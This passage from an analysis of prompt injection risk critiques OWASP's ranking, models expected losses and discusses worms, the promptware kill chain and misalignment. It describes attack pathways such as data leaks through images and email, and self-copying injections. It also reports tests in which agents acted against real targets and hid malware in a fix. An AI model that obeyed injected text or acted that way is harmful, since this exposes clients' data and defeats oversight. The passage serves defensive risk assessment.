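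A simplified version of the scoring shows how prompt injection could still come first. Suppose each risk gets a score between 0 and 1 from the vote, V, and another from the incidents, I:

total = 0.75 × V + 0.25 × I

Prompt injection would have a total score of 0.75 if it had the highest possible vote score and no incidents. A risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above two thirds to beat that total. A clear winner of the vote can therefore keep first place regardless of the incident data.

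The result also depends on whether the calculation uses scores or positions. If OWASP had averaged positions with the same weights, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would have averaged 3.5, behind any risk that came second or third on both measures. Prompt injection's first place thus mainly reflects how seriously practitioners take it, and is not proof that injections are the most common incidents.

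### OWASP's explanation for the low count

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public count understates a risk that experienced teams spend substantial sums to contain.

Defences stop some attacks, as Anthropic's tests with and without safeguards showed. A company that blocks most injections will have fewer to report.

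But security teams also work hard to prevent data leaks, and sensitive information disclosure still ranks high by both incidents and votes. OWASP would need to explain why defences reduce recorded injections so much more than recorded leaks, especially as injection has no complete fix. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If that is right, detection is unlikely to explain the low count of injections, though tight permissions could still be preventing harm.

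The explanation also accounts for harm better than it accounts for vulnerability reports. EchoLeak got a CVE number because researchers found a way past Microsoft's classifier, and a defence can make such a finding more newsworthy. There should also be plenty of clean exploits against companies with weak defences. Fogel's complaint that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them suggests there are many such companies.

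In its two largest disagreements between votes and incident counts, OWASP also trusts the votes in one case and the incidents in the other, each time accepting the more worrying figure. Prompt injection has many votes and few incidents, and OWASP concludes that the incidents understate the risk. It concludes that voters underestimate misinformation, which has few votes and many incidents. This may be prudent, but it means that no incident count, high or low, would have led OWASP to doubt the danger of prompt injection.

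### Other explanations

Under-reporting could keep injections out of the databases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, depends on voluntary reports, and MIT, which classifies those reports, warns that this inevitably causes some sampling bias. The bias probably affects injections more than most failures because victims may not notice them. A user can spot a false statement in an answer, but a victim of EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer with the hostile email missing from its sources. Vendors can also keep quiet, as Anthropic, Google and GitHub did about Comment and Control. But companies hide other kinds of failure too, so under-reporting explains the low rank only if injections go unreported more often than other failures.

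**Missing identifiers** are a related problem. GitHub's advisories, for example, don't record whether a language model was involved. OWASP's classifiers read the records, so a wrong CWE number wouldn't necessarily have misled them, but they couldn't recognise an injection if the record mentioned only its technical result.

The 1,075 records without enough detail to sort are also numerous enough to change the ranking. If all of them were injections, which is very unlikely, prompt injection would account for at least 14% of all the records. That would put it in the top ten, because an eleventh-placed category can have at most 9%.

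**Filing by consequence** has the most direct evidence. Shifat and colleagues had two people label their 100 sampled advisories with as many of OWASP's 2025 categories as applied. Prompt injection ranked third with 18 advisories, behind supply chain (44) and excessive agency (20) and just ahead of sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption (17 each).

Most of the 18 advisories had other labels as well. Ten also involved excessive agency and ten involved improper output handling, with seven in both groups. The number with at least one of these two labels is therefore

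10 + 10 − 7 = 13

which leaves at most five advisories where prompt injection was the only label. If the annotators had been allowed one label each and had chosen the consequence, the count for prompt injection would have fallen from 18 to five or fewer.

OWASP's count could have shrunk in the same way if its classifiers assigned each incident to only one category. But the comparison is imperfect because Shifat and colleagues studied one year of open-source software, whereas OWASP also included a database of AI harms, many of which involve no attacker. The third-place ranking is also uncertain because it is based on only 100 advisories.

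Practitioners may overrate the risk. Mend.io argues that security specialists think mostly about attackers, while many recorded failures happened without one, when something relied on a wrong answer from the model. Researchers also give practitioners many alarming examples. In the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, work on attacks outnumbered work on defences by 3.9 to 1. Many of the best-known injections, including EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack, were demonstrations with no known victims.

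Commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt the ranking. An OWASP press release (2026) quotes Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, as a contributor to the list. Such companies benefit when customers worry about AI, but they can sell protection against most of the ten risks, so they have no obvious reason to favour prompt injection.

The voters could be right despite the low incident count. Risk depends on the size of the loss as well as its frequency, and an agent hijacked through prompt injection with access to a company's mailbox could do far more damage than a typical wrong answer. Voters may also be thinking of the products they expect to run next year.

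Filing by consequence is the best supported of these explanations, and under-reporting probably lowers the count further. OWASP's defence effect may also contribute, but a low count is poor evidence for it because so many other causes would produce the same count.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset maintained by the GitHub user emmanuelgjr, defines "incident" broadly. It counts each real breach, CVE record and researcher's demonstration as one incident. It also includes an entry for each type of probe in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning models for flaws. A total that mixes these is a poor measure of how often criminals succeed.

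OWASP's mixture of sources also affects its ranking. Vulnerability databases record flaws, including those nobody has exploited, while a database of harms records damage. Misinformation is likely to appear mostly as damage and injection mostly as flaws, so their relative ranks depend partly on how many records OWASP took from each source. Counting flaws, demonstrations and attacks with victims separately would remove this problem.

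With those counts separated, each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What should be true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Blocked attempts are common, and similar products without safeguards suffer more successful attacks | Attack logs from products with and without safeguards |
| Under-reporting | Injections make up a larger share of companies' private records than of public ones | Confidential audits of randomly chosen companies |
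| Missing identifiers | Many vague records turn out to involve injected text | Technical details from the people who filed them |
| Filing by consequence | Prompt injection rises sharply when each incident can have both a cause and a consequence | New labels for the incidents OWASP has already sorted |
| Overrating | Practitioners expect more injections, or larger losses, than actually occur | Forecasts made in advance, compared with audited losses |

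Of these, new labels would take the least work to obtain. Two people could read a random sample of 300 incidents and record each one's cause and consequence separately. If injections caused 18% of all incidents, the sample would estimate that share to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether OWASP's count is far too low.

Attack logs would be much harder to get because vendors treat them as confidential, and no two products face the same attackers. A vendor could still run a useful test on its own service by comparing similar customers who received a new safeguard at different times. It would have to look for successful injections the same way before and after the change, since a better detector can raise the recorded count even as the real number falls.

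### What no catalogue supplies

A company that wants to know what prompt injection might cost it needs three quantities:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × Pr[success] × average loss per success

OWASP's ranking doesn't show how much more likely one risk is than the next, or how likely any of them is for a particular product. A bakery's chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours and the consulting firm's email agent both fall under LLM01. An injection might make the chatbot say something embarrassing, but it could make the agent send customers' records to a stranger.

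ATLAS's "realized" label shows that attackers have used the technique somewhere, but a company can't turn that into a yearly rate for its own inbox either. The web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found about one injection per 100,000 addresses, which is closer to a frequency. To estimate its own rate, a company would still need to know which pages its agent reads and whether the injections on them would work.

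The loss from a prompt injection attack depends on facts only the company has, such as how many records the agent can open and what a leak would cost in fines and lost customers. A CVE severity score rates the flaw and is the same whether the mailbox belongs to a small shop or a bank, so it doesn't replace these facts.

Catalogues also lag behind the attacks. Invicti reports that OWASP widened its prompt injection entry in 2026 to cover injections that persist in memory. Rehberger had demonstrated that attack on ChatGPT about two years earlier. In the meantime, a company that relied only on the entry's explicit scope could have given an assistant long-term memory without checking who could write to it.

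OWASP's definition of prompt injection is broad enough to cover text that a model wrongly obeys even when it arrives through a channel nobody had considered, but it doesn't help developers find that channel. Companies also can't estimate the number of undiscovered channels from the number of known ones, because the known total depends on how many people have been looking and which products they were able to test.

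## Using a catalogue in a risk assessment

A company can use a catalogue as a reminder to ask about poisoned memories or hidden text in emails, but it still has to work out which of these threaten its own product and how much damage they could do. Suppose an investment firm is deciding whether to buy a research assistant that browses the web, reads the firm's client files, remembers earlier conversations and sends email. The firm also has to decide what permissions to give it.

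### From data flows to a signed decision

The firm starts by diagramming every source of text that enters the model's context and every place the assistant's output can go. For each source, it notes who can write to it, which is sometimes easy to get wrong. Client files, for example, contain emails that clients wrote, even though the files look internal, and a tool's description comes from whoever runs the tool.

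The firm then matches each input to an entry in a catalogue. For example, the *AI Governance Framework* (FINOS, 2026), written for this industry by members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, lists risks and countermeasures for generative AI and links them to the EU AI Act, OWASP's lists and other standards. An input that matches no entry stays on the firm's list, because attackers can find an entry point before a catalogue includes it.

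Next, the firm asks what the assistant could do if it obeyed hostile text in each input, and how data could get out. Browsing is itself an exit, since the assistant can put data into the address of a page it requests. The results fit in a table with one row for each pathway:

| Input | Who can write to it | FINOS risk | What the assistant could do | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone with a website | Prompt injection (RI-10) | Read client files | Email, web requests |
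| Client's email in a file | Any client | Prompt injection (RI-10) | Read other clients' files | Email, web requests |
| Tool description | The tool's operator | MCP server supply chain compromise (RI-26) | Attach client data to a tool call | The tool call |
| Saved memory | Anyone whose text the assistant has read | Agent state persistence poisoning (RI-27) | Slant its research for months | Advice to staff |

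For each row, the firm estimates how often an attack would succeed in a year and what it would cost. This is the hardest step, and a range with supporting evidence is more useful than a single number.

The firm can then choose safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's own defences, and limiting what the model may do and where its output can go. Here the firm could let the assistant email only the firm's staff, and block it from opening web addresses it has composed itself.

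Finally, the firm records the residual risk and who accepts it. A NIST playbook warns that risk management suffers when responsibilities are unclear. The person who signs should be able to switch the assistant off and have to answer for a loss, which probably rules out the developer who installed it. The record should also name the model version and the changes that would reopen the decision, such as a new tool. Vendors may also change a model without telling customers, a risk FINOS lists separately (RI-05), so the firm needs to retest from time to time. The clients whose files are at stake haven't accepted the risk, and the firm has to decide what to tell them.

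### How FINOS organises the work

FINOS's *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks* sets out a similar procedure in eight steps, A to H. The firm describes the use case, the data and the model, then considers which decisions the output will affect and which regulations apply. At step F, the firm asks how someone could attack the product, and FINOS gives "prompt injection could cause data leak" as a typical finding. At step G, the firm lists controls for each risk and checks whether they are in place, producing a *risk control matrix*. At step H, it makes its decision and documents it.

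It makes sense to begin with the use case, because it determines how much error the firm can tolerate. FINOS points out that an assistant for an internal developer has more leeway than one that advises clients on investments. The drawback of this order is that security comes late. For the data step, the typical risks FINOS gives are customers' addresses reaching the model and out-of-date market data, both of which concern what the data contains. An assessor should also ask at that step who can write to each input, to find where injections can enter.

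The entries in the framework overlap. If a hostile document causes an agent to redirect a payment, the attack fits prompt injection (RI-10), agent action authorization bypass (RI-24) and tool chain manipulation (RI-25). A firm that estimated a loss for each entry and added up the estimates would count the same payment three times. It can avoid this by using one row per pathway, with all three codes in the same row.

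The framework also leaves the firm to estimate likelihood and typical loss, because RI-10 gives neither. In the real incident it describes, a chatbot embarrassed the delivery company DPD by giving customers offensive and sarcastic replies. Its hypothetical examples go as far as unauthorised commands and biased loan decisions, and no one could infer an average loss from such a range.

FINOS also describes how to turn the finished assessment into automated checks. It complains that "human in the loop" often exists in policy documents "but nowhere in the running system". It proposes testing the controls whenever developers build a new version, with human sign-off where it matters. For the research assistant, one test could try to email an outside address and stop the release if the email goes through.

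### How often injections turn up on the web

For web pages, the firm can start from a measured rate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite, which covered 1.2 billion addresses in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers searched for known injection phrases, validated the matches, and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

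The researchers then found more injections using Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers, bringing the collection to 15,387. The larger collection shows what people use injections for, but not how common they are, because the researchers went looking for them. Some injections have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI | 8,894 | Random strings or repeated nonsense |
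| Protect data | 4,093 | No training on the page, no reuse of a profile |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | A particular word that gives the AI away |
| Unclear | 2,632 | A different task from the one the AI was doing |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Praise for a product, or only positive reviews |
| Steal data | 13 | The system prompt or other secrets |

Site owners who object to AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) wrote most of these texts. About 78% were in a site's own content, and 1.4% came from user interactions.

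The rate of one page in 124,000 could be too high for a particular assistant. Just over half of the collected injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, and an assistant that reads only the page's text never receives them. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. But the rate could also be too low. A search for known phrases misses disguised text, images and most languages other than English. The archive contains little from behind login pages, and a site can show hostile text to AI agents and a clean page to the archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound.

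They also tested whether models follow these injections. They took 100 pages, each with a different injection, and asked 13 models to summarise them in four formats. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%). Small open models did so in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a line was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The test ended with the summary, so it doesn't show what an agent with tools would have done next.

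*AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious prompt injections in web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google used Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Searching for injection phrases mostly turned up articles about prompt injection, so Google had Gemini classify the candidates and people review the results. Google found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted published research at scale.

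The 32% is hard to interpret because Google gave no absolute numbers. A rise from 25 pages to 33 is 32%, and so is a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. The smaller rise could easily be chance. If the growth was real and continued at that pace, the number of pages would triple in a year (1.32^4 ≈ 3.0).

Reports from later in 2026 describe new activity but don't give a rate. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions as an anti-abuse measure, and that the company said in December it would stop. An assessor who relied only on the 2025 snapshot would have no reason to expect such prompts from a large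 cloud company.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the investment firm's assistant reads 2 million pages a year, one page in 100,000 is hostile, and the model obeys 2% of the hostile pages. These figures are for illustration, though the first rate is close to the measured one and the second lies within the range that Khodayari and colleagues found. Then

hostile pages per year = 2,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20

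expected hijacks per year = 20 × 0.02 = 0.4

Pr[at least one hijack] = 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

If only 0.1% of hostile pages hijack the model, the firm can expect 0.02 hijacks a year, and the chance of at least one falls to about 2%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the success rate, which the firm can't know precisely.

To get from hijacks to losses, suppose a leak of client data would cost £40,000, while a hijack that only spoils a piece of research would cost £500 in staff time. The firm could close the exits or buy a more resistant model:

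| | Model obeys 2% | Model obeys 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hijacks per year | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss if data can get out | £16,000 | £800 |
| Expected loss if it can't | £200 | £10 |

Closing the exits cuts the expected loss by a factor of 80 but doesn't change the number of hijacks, so a manager who judged security by counting hijacks would see no improvement.

The £16,000 figure is based on the assumption that every hijack is an attempt to steal data, but only 13 of the 15,387 injections in the collection were. At that rate, the firm could expect 0.4 × 13 ÷ 15,387 ≈ 0.0003 thefts a year, or one in about 3,000 years, and would lose an average of about £14 a year to theft. Hijacks by pages the assistant comes across by chance will mostly make it produce nonsense or undeserved praise.

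### Why the pages aren't independent

The 33% figure assumes that each of the 20 pages has an independent 2% chance. Real injections are too repetitive for that assumption to hold. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their collection, and the 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl sample were on only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each. A model that follows a template on one page will probably follow it on another.

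In the extreme case, all 20 pages carry the same text, and the model either always obeys it or never does. If there is a 2% chance that it obeys, the expected number of hijacks is still 0.4, but the chance of having any falls from 33% to 2%, and a year with any hijacks has 20. The truth is somewhere between this case and one where the pages are independent, so the firm should trust the average more than the 33%, and should ask whether it could cope with many hijacks at once.

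Injections can also stay on a page for a long time. Of the pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already had an injection in the archived copy. An analyst who checks the same hostile site every morning could therefore account for most of the assistant's encounters with injections. The Alibaba Cloud case adds another kind of dependence, since one large operator can send the same prompt to many companies' agents in the same week. An insurer that covered all those companies couldn't treat their losses as separate events.

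### An attacker who keeps trying

The rate of one hostile page in 100,000 can't be used to estimate the risk from someone who wants a particular client's file. Instead of waiting for the assistant to find a hostile page by chance, this attacker can email the firm or publish a page about a company that its analysts follow, and try new wording whenever an attempt fails.

A firm can't work out such an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding from the success rate of a single attempt, so somebody has to measure it. Zorz describes agents that researchers had trained to check each action against the user's request. Ready-made attacks on them succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker making 250 independent attempts would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. But when attackers rewrote their texts over about 250 tries, they succeeded on at most 10% of 40 tasks,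 even though the researchers had picked those tasks as known weak spots. In Anthropic's stronger coding test, by contrast, persistent attackers got through almost everywhere.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one way to estimate this risk. A test agent is given a made-up conversation in which the user has mentioned private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the private information to the attacker. Google's software refines the hostile email against the model, then measures how often it works across many different conversations, which tests whether it can extract information the attacker has never seen.

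The success rate from such a test is a much better estimate for a targeted attack than anything from a web scan, but it can still be too high or too low. Two of Google's three methods improve the attack text using the model's probability of obeying it, which an outside attacker usually can't see, so the rate may be too high. It may also be too low, because a real attacker may think of a method that Google didn't try, and the test covers only one route, from an incoming email to an outgoing one.

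For a targeted attack, the firm needs a different sum:

expected loss = Pr[someone targets the firm] × Pr[they eventually succeed] × loss

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody makes a serious attempt, and half of such attempts eventually succeed. If each success leads to a loss of £40,000, the expected loss is £1,000 a year, about 70 times the £14 from thefts that begin with a chance encounter. The real loss would probably be larger, because the attacker would choose the most valuable client. The 5% is a guess, and the available data do little to improve it. A firm with an attractive target could reasonably set it to 100% and ask only whether it could survive a successful attack.

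Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", which is fair when the attacker can keep trying. But against pages that don't target the firm, the same filter would cut expected hijacks from 0.4 a year to 0.004, which is well worth having. The firm should therefore put chance encounters and targeted attacks in separate rows, because a safeguard can be much more effective against one than the other.

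### What severity scores measure

Many companies rank flaws by severity scores, which usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to take some action, and how badly the attack affects confidential data. A formula turns the answers into a score.

None of the questions in CVSS version 3.1 covers how often an attack works. Suppose a hostile page can make an assistant leak confidential data, but do no other damage, when a user asks it to read the page. This flaw scores 6.5 if the analyst rates the attack's complexity as low and 5.3 if high. An attack that works every second time and one that works once in 2,000 attempts can therefore differ by at most 1.2 points on complexity, and two analysts could easily disagree about where "high" begins.

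CVSS lets customers adjust a score to reflect their own circumstances, for example if confidentiality is unusually important to them. AIVSS, an OWASP project, also adjusts the score for features of an agent, such as its autonomy and memory. These adjustments help to show how bad a successful attack could be, but they don't estimate how many attacks to expect, so a score can't replace the likelihood column in the firm's assessment. Scores are most useful for deciding which of several known flaws to patch first.

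### Common misuses of a catalogue

A completed checklist does not prove that a firm has covered every pathway. The firm may tick "prompt injection" because it has bought a filter, but the filter may inspect only web pages, while tool descriptions and saved memories enter the context unchecked. The framework behind the checklist may also be incomplete. The consultancy KPMG notes that the Cyber Risk Institute's AI framework for financial companies is not "an exhaustive catalog" of risks or controls.

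A large number of tests can mislead in the same way. In the research that Zorz describes, one attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained one version of the model on each set, then tried new attacks on both versions across 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the version trained on the larger set failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The larger set probably repeated the same few tricks. A vendor that advertises thousands of tests should be able to say how many different constructions and entry points those tests covered.

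Another mistake is to score prompt injection once and apply the result to every product. *Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a guide for compliance teams, sums up the risk for them as "Data exfiltration, unauthorized actions". A chatbot that only gives opening hours can do neither. If the firm rated both the chatbot and the research assistant "medium", it would waste effort on the chatbot and neglect the assistant. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, a handbook from a consortium linked to Singapore's financial regulator asks for an assessment of each use case, with reviews before and after deployment. The later reviews matter because connecting a product to a mailbox can change its level of risk.

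The last common mistake is to delete a row when a vendor announces a fix, as if the patch had closed the whole route. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that indirect injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Superhuman's assistant had much the same flaw. The firm should find out which part of the pathway the patch changed and correct only that part of the row. If the vendor removed one relay from its list of approved image addresses, images are still an exit, and the firm needs to ask which addresses remain on the list.

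## Whether a known pathway can lead to large-scale harm

An injection against the investment firm's assistant could at worst expose the firm's clients. To harm people far beyond one company, an attacker would have to hijack many products, or a few with unusual power. That could happen in three ways. One attack could work on many products because they share a model or a design. An injection could stay in a product's memory or spread through the messages the product sends. Or an attacker could hijack an agent that controls something many people depend on, such as a payment system.

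### One attack, many products

Agents built on the same model, or using the same tools, may all fail in the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, raises this possibility but finds little evidence of it in deployed systems.

To cause large-scale harm, a single injection has to reach many products before anyone reacts, work on most of them without adjustment, and have access in each to a permission that an attacker can abuse. Sending it to a mailing list meets the first condition, and any assistant that can search a mailbox meets the third. The second is harder to meet. Damianakis and Psounis note that a model's weak points depend more on its family and training than on how capable it is, so text that hijacks one vendor's model may fail on another's, but this doesn't protect customers who share a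 vendor.

The documented case closest to large-scale harm is Comment and Control, which affected coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub because all three processed text from strangers while they had access to secret keys. It was a demonstration, and the researchers attacked each tool separately. Nobody has documented a single piece of text that hijacked many customers' products at once.

A shared design also makes repairs faster. Microsoft protected every Copilot customer from EchoLeak by changing its own servers, and a mass attack would quickly give a vendor many copies of the attack to study. The attacker might have only hours, but that could be long enough to steal email from many mailboxes.

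### Injections that persist and spread

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an injection can outlast a single answer. It can sit in a mailbox or shared document and take effect whenever the product retrieves it, or it can enter the product's long-term memory, as in the attack on ChatGPT. Both prolong the harm to one user, but the injection has to copy itself to reach others.

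This requires a hijacked assistant to write the injection where another assistant will read it, and the second assistant to obey it and copy it again. As with a disease, the outcome depends on how many new cases each case causes:

R = m × q

Here m is the number of other assistants that read what one hijacked assistant writes, and q is the chance that each of them obeys the injection and passes it on. Suppose m is 20. If q is 10%, R is 2, and the tenth round of copying alone hijacks about 1,000 assistants (2^10 = 1,024). If q is 2%, R is 0.4, and the outbreak dies out after hijacking an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 assistants, including the first.

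An imperfect defence can therefore stop a worm even if it wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps trying the same target. But an attacker with a long mailing list may not need a worm. At a 2% success rate, one email to each of a million assistants would hijack 20,000 of them.

Researchers have built self-spreading injections since 2024. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes Morris II, which spread between email assistants without any action by their users, and another injection that spread between cooperating agents. In December 2025, Rehberger presented one that spread between coding assistants through shared code. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reports on a different kind of attack, in which malware uses an AI model to choose its next move.

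OpenAI disclosed its own examples on 25 September 2026. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found them in June while using GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to harden GPT-5.6. In the simplest example, an assistant included the injection in its reply to an email. Others involved a file and messages on Slack. The models that failed were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI now trains future models to resist such injections, which should lower q. Cross also cites outside commentators who advise companies to limit which agents can write and send things, which lowers m. There is still no public record of an injection spreading from one company's assistant to another's outside a test.

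### Agents with access to critical systems

A single hijacked agent could do great damage if it had authority over something many people rely on, an outsider's text could reach it, and nothing outside the model checked its actions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps defend an organisation's network. An attacker who compromised it could leave the whole organisation open to other attacks.

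Tests suggest that current models would do little to stop an injection attack. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports on coding agents that controlled robot arms, using GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. Injections in emails, vendor updates and the output of the arm's software succeeded between 82% and 91% of the time. Agents followed some of them even when the instructions contradicted the scene in front of the robot. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation. Nine and ten successes in 11 cases would give these percentages, so the sample may be very small, and the differences between models mean little.

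The closest case to large-scale harm in a commercial product is a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant. Brodt and colleagues describe how a calendar invitation could make the assistant operate smart-home devices or start a video call that showed the user to the attacker. That is alarming, but the harm is limited to one household. Harm on the scale of an attack on a power company's control room would require a deployed agent that reads strangers' text and can also change a critical system with no independent check. Companies can avoid building such an agent, though Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent can't always be isolated when its job is to act in the world.

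### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that the term "prompt injection" now hides how far these attacks have developed. They propose *promptware*, meaning prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. *Initial access*: the hostile text enters the model's context.
2. *Privilege escalation*: the text gets the model past a rule that would have stopped it.
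3. *Reconnaissance*: the hijacked model looks for data and tools it can use.
4. *Persistence*: the injection survives beyond one response.
5. *Command and control*: the attacker sends the hijacked product new instructions.
6. *Lateral movement*: the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. *Actions on objective*: the attack does its damage, such as stealing data.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) call the usual discussion of defences "dangerously myopic" because it concentrates on the injection itself. The seven stages are more a checklist than a sequence, because Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip or merge them, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) also treats them as optional and in no fixed order.

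Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026:

| Stages reached | Number of cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | GPT-4V (hidden text in an image), ChatGPT Search, AI browsers |
| 3 | 11 | Bing Chat (two cases), ArtPrompt (requests disguised as text art), Claude Computer Use (2024), DeepSeek, the Freysa agent, agents using a hostile MCP server, CamoLeak, Devin (running code), Claude Cowork, Notion AI |
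| 4 | 13 | Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024), ChatGPT's memory, a group of cooperating agents, EchoLeak, Cursor (running code), Salesforce Agentforce, Devin (opening a server to the internet), GitHub Copilot (two cases), Windsurf, Gemini Enterprise, Claude Computer Use (2025) |
| 5 | 9 | Morris II, a test application, ChatGPT (remote control), Google Assistant, Cursor (stealing credentials), Perplexity Comet, Rehberger's coding worm, ChatGPT (self-copying), Microsoft Copilot (remote control) |
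| 6 or 7 | 0 | None |

By this count, 22 cases reached at least four stages. The figure is "at least twenty-one" in the paper's abstract and "at least fifteen" in its introduction. Fifteen is the number of such cases from 2025 and 2026 alone.

Most of the 36 were demonstrations, although the paper's table has no column for this. Brodt and colleagues identify the Freysa case of November 2024 as the first real financial loss. Someone persuaded an AI agent to hand over cryptocurrency worth $47,000. But Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try this, so the money was more like a prize than stolen savings. A note in the paper's references also links the ChatGPT Search case to a cryptocurrency theft, without giving an amount.

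The count of stages depends on generous definitions. EchoLeak is counted as persistent because its email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, as any email would. If text waiting to be retrieved didn't count as persistence, 17 cases instead of 22 would reach four stages. The number of stages also doesn't measure the damage. Attacks that ran malware through Claude Computer Use and Devin reached only three stages, yet they could give an attacker control of a computer.

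Brodt and colleagues also find that attacks are becoming more complex. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. However, they chose prominent cases, and researchers get more attention for elaborate demonstrations, so the trend may reflect changes in research more than changes in crime.

In the paper's table, eleven cases involved lateral movement and two involved command and control through prompts, but no case had both. An attacker running a large campaign would want both, in order to spread the injection and still be able to direct the hijacked products. The lack of such a case is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can run code on a victim's computer can install ordinary malware to do what the injection can't.

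Defences against the later stages have received less attention. Brodt and colleagues list only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Like OWASP, they recommend planning for injections that succeed.

### Hijacked and misaligned models

Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model follows its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. A hijacked model instead follows an attacker's instructions. An email assistant that forwards a bank statement because a stranger's message told it to has no motivation of its own to do so, and without that message it would have summarised the mail as usual. A misaligned assistant might misbehave even with nothing suspicious in its context.

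Some safeguards work against both prompt injection and misalignment. An assistant that can't send email can't leak the statement, whether the cause would have been an injected instruction or its own misalignment. But a filter that removes hostile text does nothing about misalignment. Testing also differs, because a tester can look for injections much as an attacker would, while a misaligned model may hide its behaviour when it detects a test.

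Bengio and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility called tampering, in which an attacker interferes with a model's development to give it a hidden objective. The objective would be the attacker's, but it would remain in the model without any injected text. Nobody has established whether this is feasible in practice.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents with internet access and some safeguards removed attempted a hacking challenge. In ten of 122 runs, agents acted against real targets. One hid malware inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve it. The agents were working on a challenge set by the testers, not an attacker, and Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk largely because of these runs. The runs also matter for prompt injection because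 an attacker who hijacked such an agent could use the same skills.

### What the risk reports say about injection

Bengio and colleagues discuss prompt injection in their sections on cyberattacks and reliability, and consider it particularly serious when the AI system is part of a sensitive workflow. They treat loss of control separately, as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The main concern there is misaligned goals. An ordinary hijacking doesn't fit the definition, because the attacker is in control. A worm its author couldn't stop would come closer, but vendors could still shut down the products it ran on.

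Anthropic's reports from February 2026 also focus on the model's own conduct. The *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight pathways to sabotage, and none is named for a takeover by outsiders. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 defines the threat in terms of the model's own goals or mistakes.

According to the blogger's commentary, the August report considers whether an attacker could get help with a biological weapon by using injection to hijack an agent that has broad internet access and is exempt from the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic rates meaningful help by this route as extremely unlikely. Part of its reasoning is that anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could also use them to get free computing for ordinary work, which would be easier and profitable on a large scale. No significant operation of that kind has come to light, which suggests that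 the practical barriers are high.

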